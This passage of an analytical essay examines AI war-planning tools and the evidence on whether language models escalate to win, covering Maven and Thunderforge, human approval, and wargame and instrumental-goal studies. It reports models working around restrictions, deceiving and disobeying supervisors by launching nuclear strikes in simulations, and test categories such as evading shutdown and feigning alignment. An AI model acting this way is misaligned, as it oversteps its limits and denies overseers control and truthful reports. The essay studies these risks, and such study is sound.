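| Rules of engagement | Orders on when and how forces may fire | Fire on a boat only if it attacks or lays mines |

The end state and the termination criteria define success, so they limit the aim but not the means. A constraint can even lead to more drastic means, since a fleet that also has to escort neutral ships may need another port. A restraint rules out plans, which directly limits P6. Rules of engagement bind the crews, and a planner that didn't account for them would overrate any plan that depends on shooting first.

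US doctrine also requires a course of action to be "acceptable", meaning that its gains must justify its cost and risk. Plan E should fail this test even if no restraint forbids it. Officers apply the test by judgment, but a program can't apply it until someone supplies that judgment as weights, instructions or examples.

Termination criteria bear on P2, because the national leaders who approve them can also revise them, provided that somebody tells the planner.

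### Proportionality

The law of war sets limits that a government can't lift for its own convenience. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) prohibits an attack if its expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts proportionality as a rule of war.

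Proportionality works differently from the cost column in the table. Commanders apply it to individual attacks, not to whole wars, and the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths a destroyed launcher can justify. Proportionality also leaves out much of what a government cares about, such as the deaths of enemy conscripts and the loss of an ally. Because it sets only an upper limit on civilian harm, a planner that treated it as the only rule about civilians would treat an attack just below the limit the same as one that harmed nobody. The protocol partly makes up for this by requiring attackers to take feasible precautions. When several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least.

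The more useful a planner estimates a strike to be, the more civilian deaths seem proportionate. If it reports that plan C has a 0.94 chance of keeping the strait open, a legal adviser might think the bombing is enormously valuable, although it adds only 0.04 to plan B's chance. Sharadin's question about what an act is being compared with matters here too.

A country also needs a legal basis for striking the missile supplier at all, which proportionality in attack does not provide. Under the UN Charter, states may use force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization, so the war against the supplier could be illegal even if every strike in plan E were proportionate.

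AI could make compliance better or worse. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that detect passing civilians and the symbols on humanitarian sites, and that can pause an attack when they do. But it warns that the legal guardrails for AI decision support are unfinished, which raises the risk of disproportionate force.

Commanders can strengthen the rule by telling their troops how seriously to take it. Admiral Brad Cooper heads U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. In a memo dated May 26, 2026, he told his forces that protecting civilians was paramount, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Officers can act on such a memo the same day, but an AI planner with a handwritten score will keep ranking plans the same way until an engineer changes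 the weights.

### What a prohibition leaves open

Suppose the cabinet imposes the restraint in the table and forbids bombing anything on the mainland except the batteries. That rules out plans C, D and E. The planner searches again and finds plan F, which nobody on the staff had considered. F destroys the batteries and disables the coastal power grid with a cyberattack, so it bombs nothing else on the mainland. It has a 0.93 chance of success and a cost of 0.12, mostly because hospitals and water pumps lose power.

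A planner that counts only success chooses F over B, because F scores 0.93 and B scores 0.90. If it also counts costs, it stays with B, whose net value is 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, compared with 0.93 − 0.12 = 0.81 for F.

The ban did some good, since the pure maximizer would otherwise have chosen E, which has a net value of 0.565. But F is both less likely to succeed and more costly than C, which the ban ruled out. AI safety researchers call this the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. After people forbid one harmful plan, an optimizer turns to the most similar plan they failed to forbid. The drone in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment did this when it destroyed the communication tower. The cabinet can also ban attacks on power grids, but the planner might then jam the coast's telephone network or block its food imports.

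Similar behavior already occurs outside war. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around a restriction to reach data or got around a tool's limits, with minimal real-world impact.

Costs fail in the same way if they are tied to methods. Suppose the score includes deductions for bombing, occupation and attacks on third countries, but nobody thought of power grids. The deduction for F is then no more than B's 0.02, which leaves F with the highest net value, 0.91. Deducting for consequences is safer. If every expected civilian death lowers the score, whatever the cause, then the deaths of patients in a hospital without electricity count even if the designers never imagined a cyberattack. This works only if the planner foresees those deaths, and a planner with a detailed model of launchers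 may have no model of hospitals.

A government could instead list the measures that the planner may use and forbid everything else. This would rule out F, along with any good idea that wasn't on the list, such as offering to let the enemy inspect cargoes.

### Planning tools in 2025 and 2026

Thunderforge is the closest of the US military's announced tools to the planner in the strait example. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, picked Scale AI to lead the project. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes a prototype that uses large language models to help draft plans and to run wargames of alternative courses of action. Its first users were to be the American headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Staff officers review the drafts, and Scale AI promised that the tools would be "always under human oversight".

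Scale AI advertises speed. Its *Agentic Warfare* compares the advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the other's, and its *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promotes the time that staff can save. But speed doesn't settle whether P1 and P5 hold, because a fast planner could rank plans only by their chance of success or also count their costs against them.

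The Maven Smart System, built mainly by Palantir, has seen far more use. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one screen. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, it can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and a user orders the strike from the same screen. Anthropic's Claude supplied its language abilities. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that commanders could use Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets, such as radar stations and missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance.

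The United States used Maven in Operation Epic Fury, its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Admiral Cooper says in DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

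Epic Fury shouldn't count as evidence for the convergence argument. Cooper described it as a path to eliminating Iran's ability to threaten Americans and their friends, so people chose to disarm Iran and the software helped them. Maven also ranks targets and weapons, while the argument concerns a system that ranks whole campaigns. But Klare reports one relevant feature: after an attack, the system can review the damage and produce new target lists within minutes. It will therefore seldom run out of targets to suggest, and people have to decide when there has been enough bombing.

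In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, another set of tools, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders make every decision. Supervising the agents may be harder than supervising the strikes. A defense intelligence official outside the program told Defense One that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge.

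The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it in September 2026, but creating a new combatant command takes an act of Congress. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives October 1, 2027 as the target date for initial operations. The command's mission is to build up and use unmanned forces, and it does not include handing campaign planning to software. The command is still relevant to P6, because a planner connected to thousands of drones would need fewer people to carry out its plans than one that depends on ships' crews.

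A supplier can also restrict how an army uses its model. Anthropic's terms prohibited fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in 2026 the company refused the Pentagon's demand to allow "any lawful use". The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which obliged Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. By May, the Pentagon had increased the number of AI companies cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. A supplier's restrictions do little to limit an army's means if the army can switch to another supplier.

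### How far approval restrains a planner

People approve the output of all these tools, at least formally. Approval should work well against a plan like E. Attacking another country is a single, conspicuous decision that goes to the head of government, and even a hurried cabinet would probably ask why it was necessary.

Human approval works less well when the planner decides which plans the admiral sees. Suppose the screen displays the three plans with the best chance of success, which are E, D and C. An admiral who weighs costs exactly as the cabinet does will turn down E and D and approve C, the most moderate of the three, which has a net value of 0.84. He never sees B, which is worth 0.88, because it ranked fourth. This happens even though nobody programmed the planner to mislead him and he chose correctly from the options he had. The problem is easy to fix in this case, either by ranking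 the plans by net value or by always including the mildest plan that has a good chance of working.

The admiral also relies on the planner's estimates. If the planner reports B's chance of success as 0.85 instead of 0.90, B's net value appears to be 0.83, and he will choose C even from a complete list. He could catch the mistake only by making his own estimate, which is the work the planner was supposed to save him.

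A planner can also split a large decision into small ones. It might present plan C as 300 separate strikes over two weeks. An officer could find each strike reasonable, and the cabinet would never vote on whether to bomb the mainland. A restraint set in advance prevents this better than approval does, because the first strike on a mainland base would violate it.

The more targets there are, the less attention reviewers can give each one. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 people each spent 12 hours reviewing them, they would have about 14 minutes of one person's time per target to check the location, the intelligence and the likely harm to civilians. (Central Command probably had more reviewers, and its staff may have vetted many of the targets before the war.) If one recommendation in 100 is unacceptable and reviewers catch nine out of ten of those, one bad strike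 gets through for every 1,000 recommendations. If reviewers catch only half because they are rushed, five get through.

Many observers expect haste to have this effect. People often defer to a machine's recommendations, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Kane and Chaudhry think language models' fluent writing and precise coordinates make this bias worse. They also criticize a Pentagon rule that requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release, because operators may then use a model before anyone knows how it tends to fail. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

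On the first day of Epic Fury, an American cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. Klare writes that American intelligence maps didn't mark it as a school and that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the building went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and it remains unclear whether AI played a part. Human approval adds little protection when the reviewer and the software rely on the same information. Whether or not AI was involved, an officer who checked the target against the same outdated map would have approved it.

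Supporters of these tools argue that they could improve human judgment by taking over the drudgery. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, thinks decision-support software could help fewer people plan daily air operations faster and more flexibly, while maintaining quality and human judgment. It also acknowledges new risks.

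The case for human approval is much stronger if officers spend the time they save on comparing plans. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* raises the worry that militaries are giving up deliberation for speed, and the published results so far fit that worry because they show smaller staffs and more strikes, but not more time for officers to think about each strike. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Iran in 2026, Maven helped American forces strike ten times as many targets in a day as they could before.

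## Whether current AI models plan in this way

Many of the newest planning tools run on language models, so researchers can test P1 by giving such models a crisis to manage. In these experiments the models have often escalated, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons. This doesn't show that they rank plans by their chance of success. Language models learn from human writing, and a model may escalate because stories about crises tend to escalate. It may also misread the scenario or do what the prompt seems to request.

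Suppose a model with orders to keep the strait open recommends bombing the mainland. Three findings would suggest that it does so because bombing helps:

1. The model names the bombing as a means to its objective, for example by writing that the batteries can't fire without orders from the mainland.
2. It drops the bombing when the objective changes to one that bombing would harm, such as evacuating citizens from the enemy's main port.
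3. It drops the bombing when it learns that bombing no longer helps, for example because the command posts are empty.

The stated reason is weak evidence by itself, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost anything. The two changes in behavior are stronger evidence. Conversely, the plan should stay the same if the question is reworded without changing anything that affects the odds.

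### How much escalation comes from chance and wording

The best-known early experiment is by Rivera and colleagues (2024). Elbaum and Panter (2025) explain in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that a single model played eight imaginary countries for 14 days, and each day the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated, with no predictable pattern. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

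The model that escalated most was GPT-4-Base, the only one of the five without further training on human feedback. Since a base model has learned only to continue text, it seems more likely that GPT-4-Base was continuing a story about armed rivals with a war than that it was the strongest optimizer of the group.

Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They varied its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the average escalation score by 38%, and lowering it almost to zero reduced the score by 48%. If attack had consistently been the model's most probable choice, lowering the temperature should have made it attack more reliably. Much of the escalation therefore seems to have come from less probable choices.

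They also added short instructions to a prompt of about 1,800 words. When the model first had to write privately about ways to de-escalate, its score fell by 57% and its rare nuclear attacks stopped. Asking it to balance its objectives against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered the score by 28%. A 50-word summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%. The countries had the same objectives throughout, so the objectives alone can't have determined how violent the plans were.

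Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives. That omission matters because an admiral might delete the calmer instructions if they also made a fleet less likely to keep its strait open.

A planner with a stable ranking should also give the same answer when asked the same question again. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for this in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Their team comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge project. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the team varied which country the model was advising and added alarming sentences to some versions. The researchers gave every version to every model five times, with the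 answer options in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

On questions about escalation, all five answers matched only 43% of the time, and at least four matched 67% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from near ties, because the team ran the models at a temperature of 1, where a model that rates two options almost equally could pick either. But a staff that asked such a model only once would often be acting on an answer chosen partly by chance.

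The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers on escalation, depending on the model. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea. The reason could be strategic, since a country with weak conventional forces has fewer alternatives, or the models could be repeating how people write about North Korea. Jensen and colleagues say they can't judge from their study design whether such differences are appropriate.

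Touchent, another researcher they cite, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when required to reason in Japanese instead of English. This is harder to reconcile with P1, because the language doesn't affect what a strike would achieve. It may well affect which writing about nuclear weapons the model draws on.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

The best evidence for P1 comes from a simulation that recorded the models' reasoning. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Newer models have since replaced all three. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

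The models chose from 30 actions, which they saw only as verbal descriptions. Payne gave each action a hidden score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Limited use of nuclear weapons scored 450. The side that escalated further in a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

Nine of the games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game:

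| GPT-5.2 | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Typical (median) highest action | 175, moving nuclear weapons forward | 900, between threatening cities and a final warning |
| Share of games in which it used nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |

In one game, two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whichever held more territory after 15 turns would get everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then launched a limited nuclear strike and won. The first test is meant to find reasons like this one, in which the strike is a means to holding more territory at the deadline. We should also expect this from a planner that counts only success, like the one that attacks the enemy's capital on day 25 because the strait is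 nearly lost.

The open-ended games suggest the opposite. In those games, GPT-5.2 kept to restrained actions while losing, even though restraint never improved its position. In one game it described its objective as winning back territory while avoiding escalation to nuclear use. An agent that valued only victory would have changed strategy long before the end. GPT-5.2 seems to have given weight to avoiding nuclear war, but much less when defeat was certain and final.

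Even then, GPT-5.2 set aside only part of its restraint. It twice ended up in all-out nuclear war, but both times it had chosen a less severe action, which the simulation's random accidents escalated. In one of these cases, it had chosen several nuclear strikes and specified that they must hit military targets and avoid population centers.

The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so it's difficult to tell how much of the change came from the deadline. Some of those scenarios practically order the player to escalate. The one about a feared first strike includes the warning that whoever hesitates "faces total annihilation" and that success requires decisive nuclear action. Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game with that scenario, the only time any model did so deliberately. If the warning is true, a planner that counts only success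 should strike first, like Schelling's gunfighters, but so should a model that simply follows the prompt.

Claude's explanations sometimes directly show the prompt's influence. For example, Claude justified one threat against the enemy's cities by citing its role as the aggressor and "the instruction that 'this opportunity may not come again'".

The mineral scenario is a fairer test because its prompt doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it does specify who wins. Payne notes that his code never states a country's ultimate goals, so in most scenarios the models had to infer them from a description of the crisis. GPT-5.2 may have become more ruthless partly because its objective was clearer, not only because time was short. That would be a concern for military planners, because their users give them a precise objective and a date.

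Payne also mentions early rounds in which the first-strike scenario had no enforced deadline. GPT-5.2 held back in those rounds, although its prompt stated that survival depended on striking first. This is the closest available comparison to one that changes only the deadline, and it suggests that the deadline mattered.

### Whether the models stop when escalation stops helping

Payne's models often explained nuclear threats as a way to make the other side back down, but this seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats as well as strikes. The models mostly kept making threats anyway, which suggests that effectiveness was not their only reason for making them.

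But the game rewarded escalation even when the opponent stood firm, because the side that escalated further gained territory. The models may have learned this from the record of earlier turns. Their stated reason for escalating was mostly wrong, but escalating still helped them win, so the third test is inconclusive.

The same difficulty affects another of Payne's results. Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne finds this somewhat alarming. However, conceding could hardly win a game in which territory went to the side that escalated further, and several scenarios described backing down as disastrous. A model would therefore have avoided concessions whether it was optimizing to win or simply following the prompt.

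The choice of targets may be more revealing, because some targets have little military use. Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's simulation in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* and counted how often models struck civilian sites, such as hospitals and refugee camps, and dual-use sites, such as power plants and railway stations. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. In each simulation, a single model played all six imaginary countries in a 14-day air war. Each country could take up to three actions a day, not counting messages.

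| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Simulations with at least one | about two-thirds | about one-third | about one-sixth |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike on a given day, days 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| The same, days 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |

These rates are troubling in a tool for choosing targets, since deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but P1 doesn't predict them. The list of actions described a bridge strike as delaying enemy troops and a strike on a command bunker as disrupting coordination. The only effect it gave for striking a refugee camp was "extensive civilian harm". A planner that aimed only to win would have had no evident reason to bomb the camp when it could bomb an airbase instead, unless the purpose was to terrorize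 the enemy into giving in.

The civilian strikes were also a small share of the total. Six countries taking three actions a day for 14 days would take 252 actions, and five of the 30 available actions were civilian strikes. Choosing at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, compared with 3.47 for the worst model, so the models clearly avoided civilian targets, though not reliably enough.

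The rise over time has several possible explanations. The countries may have become desperate and hoped that terror would work. Each day's prompt also included a record of what had happened so far, so a model was continuing a much bloodier story late in the war than at the start. Drinkall collected the models' short explanations but left their analysis to later research. He also kept the countries' objectives fixed and varied only the region, which made no significant difference to civilian strikes. He acknowledges that the list of actions, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression.

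A better experiment would change one fact at a time. Researchers could give a model the strait scenario and the five plans, then tell it in some runs that the mainland bases are empty, and in others that the objective is now to evacuate citizens. If the model stops recommending the bombing in exactly those runs, that is good evidence for P1. If it still recommends the bombing, it has some other reason or none. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) moves toward this design by examining how models respond to the structure of a conflict and what they write in private.

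### Tests for instrumental goals

InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that He and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests models for convergent subgoals outside war. The tasks cover six kinds of behavior: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned with what people want, and deception. A second model scores how clearly each answer shows the behavior.

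In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson used these tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The last stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. If optimizing for a reward tends to produce convergent subgoals, this stage should produce them.

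The model's rate of instrumental behavior rose and then fell during training. It showed the behavior on 25% of the tasks after learning from example answers, and on 38% after training on which of two answers people prefer. The rate reached 46% early in reinforcement learning and fell to 12% by the end. A larger model from the same family went from 36% before the later stages of training to 22% at the end, though the team didn't test it in between.

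The fall is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that more optimization always leads to more power-seeking. The exact rates are less reliable, because when a different model judged the same answers, the two judges agreed on only 69% on average and 55% near the peak.

Some of the tasks also do poorly on the first test, because they prompt the behavior they measure. In one, the model has to run a climate conference that skeptics may disrupt, and has to describe "any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". A model that describes a secret scheme may just be answering the question. But harmful-sounding prompts don't explain the rise and fall, since the tasks were the same at every stage and the researchers found the same fall after correcting for harmful wording.

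For a war planner, the most important detail is what the model was rewarded for. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for correct answers in mathematics has little incentive to acquire resources, preserve itself or deceive anyone. This means P3 of the convergence argument is false for a single algebra problem, but it may well be true for a war. The fall to 12% therefore doesn't tell us what would happen to a model rewarded for winning wars.

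### Whether understanding the order is enough

Thorstad thinks language models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly stated goal regardless of the consequences. His main example is GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumors. He grants that simpler systems do pursue badly stated goals in this way. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes, put a bucket over its head so it couldn't see them. Another learned in training to collect keys as well as open chests, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. But any current language model can explain why this is a mistake, and Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

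GPT-4o was also tested in Drinkall's simulations, where it ordered at least one strike on a civilian target in about a third of the runs. It did this despite instructions to treat its decisions as if they had real consequences for human lives. So the same model can reject an atrocity when asked about it directly and still choose one during a long simulated war. Thorstad's question was also unusually easy because it was about a single monstrous act, while a planner makes hundreds of choices, most of them without any warning that they could cause serious harm.

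This doesn't refute Thorstad. GPT-4o chose 1.5 civilian strikes out of as many as 252 actions, which is hardly pursuing victory regardless of the harm. GPT-5.2's long refusal to use nuclear weapons in games it was losing supports him more strongly, since the rules rewarded escalation.

But a model that understands a harm may still give it too little weight. Before its nuclear strike in the mineral game, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a strike could bring retaliation. In another game, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and in the same turn it threatened the enemy's cities. Both models understood their situations. Thorstad's reply gives a good reason to doubt that a language model will ignore harm to people, but P5 requires only that it give that harm too little weight.

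It's also uncertain whether more capable models will do better. Fujimoto and Benz summarize a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models newer than those Rivera tested, including some trained to reason at length before answering. In simulations, these models engaged in catastrophic behavior and deception without being told to, and disobeyed a supervisor's commands by carrying out nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't reduce the risk. Outside simulations, models have also worked around restrictions they could presumably understand.

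A model may treat an imaginary crisis between "State Alpha" and "State Beta" as a game, so its choices may not show what it would do in a real one, just as people who launch missiles in a strategy game aren't showing what they would do with real missiles. This is a reasonable doubt about all of these experiments, but it is less reassuring for planning than for other uses. Military staffs spend most of their time on exercises and hypothetical plans, and a model that treats those as games may recommend a plan that officers later use.

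### Planners trained on a mission score

All the wargames above used models that had learned mainly from human writing. A planner could instead learn by reinforcement, playing thousands of simulated wars and earning a point for each success. AlphaGo improved in a similar way.

For such a planner, P1 is close to being true by design. Suppose engineers trained one in Payne's simulation and rewarded it only for victories. Because the side that escalates further usually gains territory there, the planner would probably learn to escalate even if it had never read about the Cold War. It would also have no reason to spare cities unless the simulation deducted points for hitting them. Thorstad's reply doesn't help here, because this training doesn't teach the planner what people mean by an order.

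*WARBENCH* (2026), a set of tests for military language models, warns that optimizing purely for enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating the mistakes of attrition warfare, in which armies tried to win by wearing the enemy down. If the simulation's designers believe that attrition works, the planner's results will support that belief.

The first test is of little use for a planner like this, which may not be able to explain its choices in words. The other two still work, and they can also help show whether the planner looks ahead by simulating each plan or has only learned a habit of bombing. Suppose the engineers change the simulation after training so that bombing the mainland no longer helps. A planner that looks ahead should stop bombing, because its simulations would show that it no longer helps. A planner with only the habit would continue, much as the agent in CoinRun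 ran to the end of the level after the coin had moved. The habit could be more dangerous, since it would lead to bombing even when bombing makes success less likely.

Developers could also combine the two kinds of training. They already take models that have learned from human writing and train them further on problems with checkable answers, such as the mathematical problems used for OLMo-3. A military developer could use wargames instead. The resulting planner would understand an order as well as any language model does, but would also have been rewarded repeatedly for winning. GPT-5.2 kept some limits on its targets even when it used nuclear weapons, but none of these experiments shows whether such limits would survive training that rewarded only victory.
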